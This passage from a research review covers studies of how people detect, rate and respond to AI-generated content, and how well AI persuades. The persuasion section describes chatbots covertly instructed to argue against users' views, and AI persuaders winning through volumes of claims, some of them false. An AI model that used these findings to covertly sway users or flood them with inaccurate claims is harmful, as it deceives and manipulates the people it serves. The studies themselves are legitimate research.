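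These figures also allow a rough estimate of crowding. If AI works made up 30% of the 200,000, people uploaded about 140,000 other works, slightly more than before. Those works received 88% of the comments, and the total number of comments had not changed, so each would have received nearly a fifth fewer on average than before. The estimate combines rounded figures from different weeks, and other things changed at the same time. Users could hide AI works, Pixiv ranked them separately, and in May 2023 it tightened its rules after complaints from artists, some of whom left in protest.

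Studies of other platforms either don't cover a large rise in AI content or don't record how users' response changed. In *Are We in the AI-Generated Text World Already?*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2024) estimated that the AI share of articles on the blogging site Medium rose from about 2% in 2022 to 37% in October 2024. AI articles averaged 69 likes, compared with 128 for human articles, and the gap remained among authors with similar numbers of followers. But they pooled articles from different dates, so the comparison can't show whether the gap grew or shrank as AI articles spread.

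In *Machines in the Crowd?*, La Cava, Aiello and Tagarelli (2025) compared AI comments on Reddit with other comments from the same community and month, using data from 2022 to 2024. Scores, meaning upvotes minus downvotes, differed clearly in 26 of 102 comparisons, and the AI comments scored higher in 25 of those. Seven of the 25 came from a forum for teenagers, where the detector had flagged repetitive, unpunctuated text even before ChatGPT existed, so some of these may have little to do with chatbots. AI comments never exceeded about 9% of the total in any community and month, and La Cava and colleagues describe their matching as weak because it ignores topic and the author's popularity.

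The clearest sign of a changing audience comes from art communities on Reddit, where AI content was rare. *Examining the Prevalence and Dynamics of AI-Generated Media in Art Subreddits* (Matatov, Aubin Le Quéré et al., 2024) studied 57 of these communities up to the end of 2023. Image posts that the poster declared as AI, or that commenters suspected, made up less than 0.5% of the total. Yet comments accusing artists of using AI became more negative over time, especially in communities without a rule about AI. This suggests that what people see elsewhere can make them more hostile, so a platform's own share of AI posts may be a poor guide to how its users will respond. But people who suspected nothing, or didn't mind, left no such comments, so the result doesn't show how the average viewer changed.

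A better study would record views and responses every month, and compare AI and human posts of similar length and topic by the same authors. It would separate people from automated accounts, and long-standing users from newcomers, because an audience can change when its members change their minds or when different people join. Researchers would also need to record every change to the platform's ranking and rules, and regularly test the detector on posts whose origin they know. If responses per view fell equally for AI and human posts, crowding would be a likely explanation. If they fell only for AI posts of unchanged quality, readers would probably have become less willing to respond to them.

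## Experiments on recognising and labelling AI work

Platform records show how many people responded to an AI-generated post, but rarely whether they knew AI had made it. In an experiment, researchers can ask participants whether they knew. They can also put different labels on the same work to find out how much beliefs about its origin affect the score.

### Growing suspicion on r/RealOrAI

Members of r/RealOrAI, a Reddit forum, discuss whether photographs, videos and other media are real or AI-generated. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now* (Elmas, 2026) examined their posts from May 2025 to April 2026. In some posts, a member who already knows the answer challenges the others to work it out. After 12 hours, a bot scores the comments from 0 (everyone thinks the item is real) to 1 (everyone thinks it is AI) and asks the poster for the answer. Elmas had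 both a score and an answer for 285 posts, 119 with AI-generated items and 166 with real ones.

The forum classified 72.3% of the items correctly. It recognised 95 of the AI items (80%) but also mistook 55 of the real ones (33%) for AI. In signal detection terms, its sensitivity (d') was about 1.3 and its response bias (c) was about −0.2, meaning it leaned towards answering "AI".

The forum's tendency to judge items as AI grew over the year. The odds that it would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.007). The odds that it would recognise an AI item rose by about 14% a month, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.056). The two changes roughly cancelled out in their effect on accuracy. The paper's regression found no significant decline in accuracy (p = 0.22), although its introduction describes accuracy as declining.

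A rough calculation suggests that the forum's users closely resembled the invented audience that grew more suspicious without getting better at telling AI items from real ones. If both trends pass through the forum's averages halfway through the period, the share of real items called AI would have risen from about 18% to 53%, and the share of AI items recognised from about 66% to 89%. Sensitivity would then have fallen from 1.3 to 1.2, while response bias moved from +0.3 to −0.7.

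However, the items changed as well as the judges. Someone trying to fool the forum might look for stranger real photographs once members have got used to the easy ones. Better image generators could also have made AI items harder to spot while practice made members better at spotting them, and these two changes could offset each other, leaving d' nearly constant.

The forum's members also don't represent the public well. They joined because they like looking for AI, and they know that any post may be a test. Around 42% of the verified items were AI, so suspicion is justified more often there than it would be with a friend's holiday photographs. Members read each other's comments before answering, so the score reflects group discussion rather than independent judgements. Activity rose sharply only in May 2025, and some of the change may have come from new members. The score covers only 285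 of the 898 challenges, because many had too few comments or no answer from the poster.

By contrast, *Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) found that participants tended to classify posts as human-made, especially social media posts. It describes their performance as slightly better than random guessing, but reports a sensitivity (d') of 1.64, at which an unbiased judge would be right about 79% of the time.

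In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) analysed 863 critical reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers, collected around the start of March 2026, and found that only 4.4% suggested AI had written the book. The figure was 35% for books about generative AI (13 of 37 reviews) and below 6% in each of the other seven categories, which included gardening and American history. Some reviewers pointed to evidence, such as an author who didn't seem to exist, while others used "AI-generated" as an insult for formulaic writing. A count of accusations therefore includes some reviewers who hadn't concluded that a machine wrote the book, and it misses readers who suspected it but didn't say so.

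### Why results range from guessing to near-perfect accuracy

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Can Humans Tell?*, had 1,054 people rate pieces of news text on a scale from "certainly machine" to "certainly human". The average ratings of human and machine text did not differ significantly. This is weak evidence that people were guessing, because about 98% of the pieces were machine-written. Perhaps 46 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human text, and so small a sample could easily miss a modest ability to tell the two apart. The reported numbers also conflict. The paper says each person judged at least five pieces, which would make more than 5,000 judgments rather than 2,318.

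People also did little better than chance in an online test of images. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports that 165 users got 54% right. The test mixed real photographs of men and women with pictures the image generator Midjourney had produced from the same descriptions. Pavão ran each description several times and kept the most realistic results, as people who post such pictures often do, so the test shows how well people identify hard cases.

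Portraits gave a very different result. *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026) reports that 1,664 people, who each judged 20 faces between August 2025 and January 2026, got 85.2% right on average. Two thirds of the faces in the pool were AI-generated, so calling every face AI would have scored about 67%, but most participants did much better. People who said they came across AI more often were somewhat more accurate (a correlation of 0.25 among phone users and 0.13 among computer users). Accuracy fell with age, by about six percentage points per decade on phones.

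The most accurate judges were in a much smaller study. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) paid people to read whole non-fiction articles, judge whether AI had written each one, and explain why. Four people who rarely or never used chatbots for writing did little better than chance on the first 60 articles. One who edited chatbot text every day was almost perfect, so the team recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, who did nearly as well. The majority vote of these five was wrong on only one of 300 articles.

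Three of these studies, including the one of the forum, report how often judges said "AI" to each kind of work, so their sensitivity can be compared:

| Judges and material | Says "AI" to AI works | Says "AI" to human works | d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/RealOrAI, mixed media (Elmas) | 80% | 33% | 1.3 |
| Web users, hand-picked images (Pavão) | 52% | 44% | 0.2 |
| Four people who seldom wrote with AI, articles (Russell and colleagues) | 57% | 52% | 0.1 |
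| Five people who often wrote with AI, articles (Russell and colleagues) | 93% | 3% | 3.3 |

These results can all be right. The last two rows cover the same 60 articles, so the difference in results must come from the judges. The experienced group knew which words chatbots overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the others took any fancy word as a sign of AI and expected people to make fewer grammatical errors than machines. But nine people are too few to show how common such skill is, especially since the team chose four of them because they resembled a top scorer.

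Accuracy also depends on the material. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies, collected 34 estimates of accuracy and found that only eight were clearly above 50%. These were all three estimates for voices, three of the seven for images, and two of the 24 for text. Within Pavão's set, the share of users who judged an image correctly ranged from 26% to 87% across images, so a researcher's choice of images could make the public seem good or bad at the task.

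Feedback helps people correct wrong ideas about what AI text looks like. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), 254 Czech speakers saw pairs of texts, one by a person and one by GPT-4o, and learned to tell them apart when they were told immediately whether they were right. Members of r/RealOrAI get answers after 12 hours. Someone scrolling through a feed usually gets no answer, and can grow more suspicious over the years without becoming more accurate.

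Skill at spotting one generator may not carry over to the next. One of Russell's five experts recognised between 87% and 100% of the articles by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but only 17% of those by OpenAI's newer o1-pro, and none of those o1-pro wrote when prompted to sound more human. The other four still did well. The newest generators in these experiments date from 2025, so the results provide little evidence of how recognisable the models of late 2026 are.

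People differ widely in how well they recognise AI work, and this is the important finding for reception measures. If experience with chatbots improves this ability, audiences will get better at it as more people write with AI. The studies can't establish this because they compared different people at one time, and keen users of AI may already have been more attentive readers.

### Blind comparisons of prose and advertisements

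Readers who can't tell who wrote a text can still say which of two texts is better. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked AI models and graduates of creative writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 well-known authors. Chakrabarty also worked on the study of Amazon sales. The judges were 28 readers with the same training as the human writers and 516 other college-educated readers. They compared unlabelled pairs of passages, one by a human and one by an AI, and chose which was better written and which was closer to the author's style.

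The AI passages came from models given only instructions and examples, or from versions of ChatGPT that the team had trained further on one author's complete works (*fine-tuning*). The team reports odds ratios, which compare the odds that an AI passage wins with the odds that a human one does. Odds ratios can make a preference look stronger than it is, so the table also gives approximate percentages.

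| AI passages | Question | Trained writers chose AI | General readers chose AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted | Writing quality | 27% (odds ratio 0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Prompted | Closeness to style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Fine-tuned | Writing quality | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Fine-tuned | Closeness to style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

General readers judged the prompted AI passages to be better written than those by trained writers, but trained writers judged them worse, so a developer's conclusion about quality would depend on which group it tested. The general readers barely agreed with one another about quality (an agreement score of 0.08, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), while the trained writers agreed moderately (0.41). Because the general readers' tastes differed so much, their average judgement could change if the next sample contained a different mix of people.

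Both groups preferred the fine-tuned passages, which is good evidence that readers can like AI prose more than skilled human prose when they don't know its origin. This evidence comes from short passages in someone else's style, and a novel also has to stay coherent for 300 pages. Pangram, the detector that both Amazon studies used, flagged 97% of the prompted passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Those studies would therefore have counted most books written with fine-tuned models like these as human.

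People also preferred AI-generated advertisements. In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 800 Americans a human-made and an AI-generated advertisement for the same invented phone, and 59.1% chose the AI one. The advantage was largest for advertisements that appealed to authority (63.0%) and almost disappeared for those that stressed limited supply (51.5%). The selection process somewhat favoured the AI advertisements, because a team member picked the most appealing of several versions from three models.

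After choosing an advertisement, participants guessed which one was AI-generated. Those who guessed correctly were almost evenly split: 50.3% had chosen the AI advertisement and 49.7% the human one. Among those who guessed wrongly, 71.5% had chosen the AI one. Meguellati and colleagues call this gap of 21.2 percentage points a "detection penalty" and say that AI still won despite it, because 50.3% is more than the 40.9% of all participants who chose the human advertisement. But the 50.3% should be compared with the 49.7%, since both figures describe people who guessed correctly.

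The gap may not be a penalty for AI work, because participants guessed which advertisement was AI-made after choosing the one they preferred. They may have assumed that the one they had rejected was artificial, and 59% did name that one. Suppose nobody could detect AI, 59.1% chose the AI advertisement on its merits, and everyone then had a 59% chance of naming the rejected one as AI. Those who happened to guess correctly would have chosen the AI advertisement about 50% of the time and the rest about 67%, a gap of 17 points without any dislike of AI.

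### Taking the best work for human

A much larger dataset shows the same link between liking a picture and thinking a human made it. In 2024, the blogger Scott Alexander asked his readers to say which of 50 pictures were AI-generated and to name their favourite. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Beauty Is Human*, analysed the answers of 11,123 people, whose median accuracy was 60%. People judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while everyone else judged the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. After allowing for differences between people and between pictures, the researchers estimated the gap at 22.1 percentage points, and it was about as large for AI pictures as for human ones.

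Chen and colleagues suggest that people treat their enjoyment of a picture as evidence that a person made it. People may also enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, particularly as participants named a favourite only after judging all 50. The team also describes an earlier experiment with 65 people, which varied whether they rated the images or guessed their origin first, and found the same link between enjoyment and belief in either order. The link is therefore unlikely to come only from asking for the guess first, but the experiment doesn't show whether enjoyment causes the belief or the belief causes enjoyment.

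Researchers should be careful when they compare the ratings of people who recognised AI work with those of people who didn't. If people are less likely to suspect AI when a picture is good, the works they identify as AI will mostly be the worse ones, and the low ratings that unprejudiced judges give those works will look like prejudice against AI.

Respondents' general opinions of AI art had a fairly small effect on their choices. Of those who liked AI art most, 60% picked an AI picture as their favourite. Of those who disliked it most, 47% did, and many of them believed that a person had made the picture. Hostility to AI could therefore grow for some time without lowering the scores of works that people don't recognise as AI, and then lower them quickly once a platform began to label them.

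### What a label changes

An *AI label* is a notice telling the audience that AI made or helped to make something. To measure its effect, researchers have to assign labels at random to the same work, so that any difference in ratings is a response to the label. To measure the response to the work itself, they compare different works under the same label or no label. *Human Bias in the Face of AI* (2024) made both comparisons. Raters had little preference between unlabelled AI and human texts, but they preferred texts labelled "Human Generated" even when the researchers had swapped the labels.

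An AI label usually lowers ratings a little. In mid-2024, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*) showed a random sample of 3,861 British adults a news article about a universal basic income. Half also saw a note at the end saying ChatGPT had generated the article. The note lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 on a five-point scale, equivalent to one reader in six rating it a point lower. It also reduced readers' interest in learning about the policy, but didn't significantly change their support for it.

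Altay and Gilardi found earlier that AI labels also made headlines seem less accurate and made people less willing to share them. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) reports that Altay and Gilardi linked this scepticism to readers' assumption that AI had done all the work. If so, the effect depends on the wording of the label as well as on attitudes to AI, and a label describing light editing might have a smaller effect.

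Labelling creative work as AI-generated also lowers its ratings. Raj, Berg and Seamans, in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, ran 16 experiments on poems and stories with about 27,000 participants. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* puts the average penalty at 6.2%, which would take a story from 5 points out of 7 to about 4.7. Changing the story's perspective, humanising the AI or presenting the work as a collaboration with a person didn't reliably reduce the penalty. In one experiment, the AI label also lowered ratings of stories that had won a writing competition between 2018 and 2022, so the penalty can't be only a reaction to bad AI prose.

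Chen and colleagues summarise several experiments in which people found the same painting less beautiful, profound and valuable when they believed that AI had made it. They also reanalysed a poetry experiment in which readers who didn't know the authors rated AI poems higher than human ones. Naming the author changed ratings by about as much as the difference between poems that readers believed to be human and poems they believed to be AI. A label can therefore reverse a ranking. For example, if readers would rate an AI poem 0.3 points above a human one without labels, and labelling it as AI lowers its rating by 0.4 points, the human poem ends up 0.1 points ahead.

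*How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect* (2024) found that telling readers about AI help lowered their average ratings of a text and often made them disagree more. It also found that disclosure may significantly reduce the share of top-ranked texts that contain AI-generated content. Charts, prizes and bestseller lists record only the top of a ranking, so a label that lowers average ratings slightly may have a larger effect on them.

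People don't always act on the lower ratings they give. Martin Abel of Bowdoin College gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a person or AI, and asked how much money or work they would give to finish reading it. The AI label lowered their assessments of the story, but made no difference to how long they spent reading or how much they would pay. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. This suggests that a 6% fall in ratings needn't mean a 6% fall in sales, at least for readers who have already started the story.

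AI labels on social media seem to affect engagement very little. Tubefilter's *TikTok's AI labels might not be effective* (2026) quotes two studies from 2025. One found that labels "did not significantly change" how users engaged with posts, and the other found that simple AI labels tended to have little impact on how likely people said they were to engage. But the label's design may matter. *The paradox of AI content labeling* (Gong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested clear, ambiguous and no labels on 760 people in imitations of TikTok and the Chinese video site Bilibili, and found that ambiguous labels acted as barriers.

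Labels may affect engagement less than they affect ratings, because a person can like a funny video in a second without noticing the label or caring whether the events happened. But a question about accuracy makes people think about the source. A developer testing whether labels affect an audience could therefore get different results from likes than from a survey about the same post.

Labelling AI posts can also affect how people respond to unlabelled posts. LeeYouk describes an experiment by Höltervennhoff and colleagues in which labels on AI images made people less likely to believe false claims that used those images, but more likely to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images. The labels also made people less likely to believe true claims that used AI images. If a researcher compares labelled AI posts with unlabelled human posts, the labels can therefore change responses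 to both.

On real platforms, an unlabelled post may still be AI-generated. In an audit that LeeYouk cites, researchers uploaded content carrying standard signals of AI origin to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube, and only 61% of it received a label. Comparing labelled with unlabelled posts would therefore mix the effect of the label with the effects of whatever determines which posts get one.

### Few comparisons across years

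Most of these experiments tested people at one time, so they can't show whether audiences have changed. The work of Raj and colleagues comes closest to a series on labels, and found a penalty that persisted from March 2023 to June 2024. But the texts and questions varied between experiments, and Michigan Ross calls it an open question whether the penalty will last, shrink or reverse as AI writing spreads.

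Wang and colleagues found tentative evidence that the label's effect could shrink. About half of their participants read a short explanation of generative AI and its use in news writing before reading the article. The label lowered perceived accuracy less for them than for the other participants. However, reading a paragraph of explanation is very different from seeing AI content for years.

The ratings penalty for labelling an article as AI-written could shrink even if readers dislike AI writing as much as before. If readers began to assume that unlabelled articles were AI-written too, they would trust those articles less, and the gap between labelled and unlabelled articles would narrow. Researchers could check for this by adding a third group who are credibly told that a person wrote the article, and by reporting each group's ratings as well as the differences between groups.

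No published study appears to have shown the same AI works to comparable samples of the public in different years and asked the same questions. Elmas's data cover almost a year, but the items were new each month. Dibia offers the reviews from early 2026 as a baseline for later studies and plans to release them with the scoring method. Kim and Kim describe their results as a snapshot of one point in time.

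Pavão has published the images and results, so another researcher could give the same test to new volunteers. Both rounds would need samples recruited in the same way to show a change in the public, but Pavão's volunteers came mostly through social media and personal contacts. Comparing sensitivity and response bias between the rounds would then show whether people had become better at spotting the flaws of that version of Midjourney or only more suspicious of images in general. The researcher would also need images from newer generators, because people who had learned to recognise the older images might still be guessing about newer ones.

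## Persuasion experiments, in surveys and in everyday use

A reader can rate an essay lower because AI wrote it and still be persuaded by it. Persuasion experiments therefore measure whether people's opinions or behaviour change, regardless of what they think of the writing. Two large studies from 2026 seem to conflict on how persuasive AI is. In one, chatbots changed people's minds more than champion debaters did. In the other, a chatbot covertly argued against its users' views for eight weeks and hardly changed them.

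### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, run between October 2025 and May 2026, in which persuaders tried to persuade 6,923 people across 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement, from 0 to 100, with one of ten British policy positions, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Software paired them at random with a person or an AI model, and nobody told them which. The researchers instructed the models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to persuade by providing information.

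Some participants instead chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a non-political topic. They formed an *active control*, a group that does a similar task but sees no arguments. People's ratings can change between the first and second time they are asked because they answer carelessly or because a pleasant chat puts them in an agreeable mood. These changes should be about equal in both groups, so comparing the groups removes them from the estimate of the persuasive effect.

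| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect compared with control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 13 earlier conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours | 9.7 | 4.1 |

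The debaters, who included four world champions, had good reasons to try hard. They chose the issues themselves and competed for prizes of up to £1,000 in a tournament that had started with 1,154 people. For coaching, they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, and see what it would have said at any point in their own transcripts. They did slightly better afterwards, but the gain could easily be due to chance.

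Even here, the size of AI's lead depends on which AI results are used. The debaters trailed by 4.6 points when the team pooled AI's results from all three experiments, but by 6.0 points when the team used only those from the debaters' own experiment. The 4.1-point figure for the coached debaters also comes from a single experiment, so it should be compared with the 6.0.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation. Hackenburg's team recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years, and compared them with Claude Opus 4.6. Relative to the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, a lead of 14.7 pence. The paper describes AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is uncertain because the canvassers'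 effect could plausibly be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The estimate of the lead is more precise, at between 11.3 and 18.1 pence. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is also much easier than signing up for a monthly donation, and typing to strangers may not suit people who are used to persuading in person.

### Length, speed and the number of claims

AI averaged 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg's team held some of the AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' length and speed. This cut AI's effect by 4.2 points and left it tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points, give or take less than two. The same models can therefore beat champion debaters or only match them, depending on the limits on reply length and speed.

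The limit also reduced the number of fact-checkable claims the AI made per conversation, from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, groups that made more claims were more persuasive, and the number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups. After adjusting for the number of claims, the team found no clear difference between AI and human persuaders. The claims didn't have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number did, and participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when more of the claims were false.

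This is good evidence that AI's lead came from how much it wrote and how fast, but weaker evidence that the claims themselves persuaded people, because the limit also made the messages shorter and slower. Hackenburg and colleagues offer three explanations for why claims might matter. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include an argument that suits the listener, or people may take a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case. Which explanation is right matters more if AI persuasion is common. Someone who has already heard 30 of the 37 claims will be harder to persuade if claims work because they are new to the listener, but having heard them before may matter less if people are impressed by the number.

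### Ten months later

In September 2026 the team invited everyone back, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same policies again, most of them about ten months after their conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger. In the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation four and a half months later.

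A lasting effect of 1.9 points from one 14-minute chat is still notable, and it suggests that participants hadn't only been telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But the effect measured right after the chat was almost seven times as large. The follow-up can't show why the effect faded. People may have forgotten the arguments or met opposing ones in the months between.

### Eight weeks with a chatbot that took sides

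Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in conditions closer to everyday use. They built a chatbot service with web search, voice and image features, and recruited users by emailing registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks. The first group used an unmodified chatbot. The second used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The third used the unmodified chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

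The secret instructions allowed the chatbot to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only when the subject fitted naturally. Velez's team chose the topic because few Americans have firm views on it and because it relates to everyday questions about jobs and money.

Even so, the chatbot mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of the group's conversations overall. After five weeks, only a third of the group had encountered the topic. The team then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page, which raised the share to 60% by the end.

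Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.069. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also treated one of their questions as an imaginary ballot proposal. There, covert persuasion changed about 1 vote in 100, which could be chance, and the open conversation changed about 21 in 100.

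### Why the two studies do not conflict

Hackenburg's experiments measured the effect of a conversation that takes place. The covert part of Velez's experiment also counted the people for whom it never took place. In simple terms,

average effect on everyone = share of people reached × average effect on those reached

The covert instructions raised the share of people who had at least one conversation arguing against their view by 51 percentage points. Dividing 0.034 by 0.51 gives an effect of about 0.07 on the people reached, assuming the instructions affected nobody else. Failure to reach people therefore explains a factor of about two. The other factor of five is because these conversations persuaded people much less than the open one did.

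One likely reason is that the covert mentions were short. The sentences naming basic income had a median total of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the open one. That few words can't hold many claims, so Hackenburg's results would also predict a small effect. Timing may matter too, because researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, whereas a covert mention could be weeks old by the final survey. Among people who had an opening for the topic within 24 hours of the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14, twice as large, though these people may have differed from the rest in other ways.

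Like Hackenburg's main result, the open conversation shows that AI can change many people's minds when they sit down to discuss an issue. The team had also tested its two chatbot models on volunteers from the survey site Prolific. One conversation about basic income moved their opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with one model and 0.82 with the other, compared with 0.36 for voters in the field experiment. The two tests may have differed in other ways, but one possible reason for the gap is that Prolific volunteers, who took part in most of the experiments in this section, are easier to persuade than other people.

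A campaign deciding whether to use volunteers or chatbots for its text-message service needs Hackenburg's figure. A regulator worried that a company might secretly bias its chatbot needs something closer to Velez's, along with an estimate of how often users discuss politics. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis in which elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026.

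The covert effect could be larger if a company trained a model to be persuasive instead of only giving it instructions, or let it raise the subject more often. But it could also be smaller outside the experiment. Participants earned money for holding at least ten conversations a week, which probably gave the model more chances to raise the subject than ordinary use would, and people's views on most election issues are firmer than their views on basic income.

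### Repeated conversations

Neither study tests saturation, where AI persuasion is so common that people meet it constantly and from several sides. Hackenburg's participants met one persuader at a time, and the covert chatbot rarely reached its users. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) leaves open what would happen if someone flooded social media with AI-generated political content. Evidence on the effects of such a flood therefore comes from studies of its separate parts, starting with repetition.

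In Velez's experiment, more exposure didn't produce more persuasion. The team used people's earlier conversations to predict how often basic income would come up. The third of people with the highest predictions had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third with the lowest, but their views didn't change any more. Weekly surveys showed no build-up over time either. The difference between one brief mention and two is small, so these results provide little evidence about the effect of 50.

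A quiz experiment offers better evidence that people adapt. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to ten questions, each with two options. A chat partner, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for succeeding, tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a person.

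Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question, which would leave about four points by the tenth. The human persuaders did equally well throughout. A one-question quiz would therefore have given Claude a lead of about 13 points instead of 7.6. A second model, DeepSeek v3, showed a similar decline.

The decline was clear only when the models argued for wrong answers. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, they followed its advice 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. Liu and colleagues conclude that people learned to discount the model once they had seen it mislead them. The researchers explored these patterns after the main analysis, so the result needs to be replicated.

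This kind of learning may be slower in politics. A quiz taker who knows the answer can catch a false argument immediately, but Hackenburg's participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. It is unclear whether people who stop trusting one chatbot would trust another less.

### Rival persuaders

The people and AI models in Hackenburg's experiments competed for the best score but never argued with each other in front of the same participant, so the 4.6-point lead doesn't show what a voter would think after hearing a debater on one side and a chatbot on the other.

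Competition could also cancel out changes in opinion without lowering either side's measured effect. Suppose each of two campaigns has a chatbot that moves voters 10 points its way, and the effects add up. Voters who talk to both would end where they began. But an experiment that took voters who had already talked to one chatbot and randomly assigned some of them to talk to the other would still find a 10-point effect. The measured effect would fall only if hearing one side made people more resistant to the other, or if they stopped paying attention to both.

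Research on real campaigns suggests that persuasion is hard when voters hear from every side. Velez and colleagues cite Kalla and Broockman's 2018 analysis of 49 field experiments, which found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in general elections. They also cite Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, who found small effects across 59 experiments on political advertising, regardless of the message, sender or context. Rival messages may partly explain these results, but so may party loyalty, since most voters in a general election already know which side they support. The experiments weren't designed to separate these explanations, and they tested leaflets, calls, visits and advertisements rather than long conversations with AI.

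### A better-informed control group

An active control doesn't prevent the changed baseline described earlier, in which the control group already knows the arguments. Hackenburg's control group heard nothing about the policy during its chat, but its members could still draw on what they had read or heard before.

In Hackenburg's results, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, which suggests that prior knowledge matters. The lead was 8.7 points among people with low initial agreement and 3.7 among those with high initial agreement, perhaps because the second group had less room to move. If widespread AI material taught people the main arguments or won them over, a later test could find a smaller lead for the same model. But people who know more about an issue also differ in other ways, such as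 their interest in politics, so the comparison can't show how teaching people about the issue would change the lead.

The control group could encounter these arguments without talking to a political chatbot. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs giving their political opinions, and then had AI models write alternatives for them to edit. The writers preferred the AI version 63% of the time. Readers who didn't know which was which found the AI-assisted paragraphs much more informative, and thought their writers were more confident and somewhat more extreme. If people post such paragraphs under their own names, a control group in a future experiment will have read AI-written arguments and believed that other people wrote them.

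### Whether people reject arguments they know come from AI

The best test of a simple label found no sign that people dismissed messages labelled as AI-written. If people did dismiss such messages, a flood of AI persuasion might limit itself. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message supporting one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They randomly assigned participants to read that the author was an expert AI model, to read that it was a human policy expert, or to see no label. According to the 2025 preprint, GPT-4o wrote the messages and the fieldwork took place in July 2024.

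Support for the policies rose by 9.74 points on average. Messages with the AI label moved people 0.11 points more than those with no label, with a 95% interval from 1.73 points less to 1.96 points more. A label like this one might therefore remove up to about a sixth of the effect, but probably not half. Almost everyone who saw the AI label believed it, though older participants responded less well to it than to the human label.

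The AI label called the model an expert, so it may have helped as well as hurt. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes another experiment in which people judged arguments labeled as AI-written less persuasive than identical arguments with a human label, especially when the human was an expert. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still change their minds. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment by Ballot and colleagues in which 554 people discussed COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a language model. The discussion reduced belief in the theories, and the reduction was larger when participants thought they were talking to a person.

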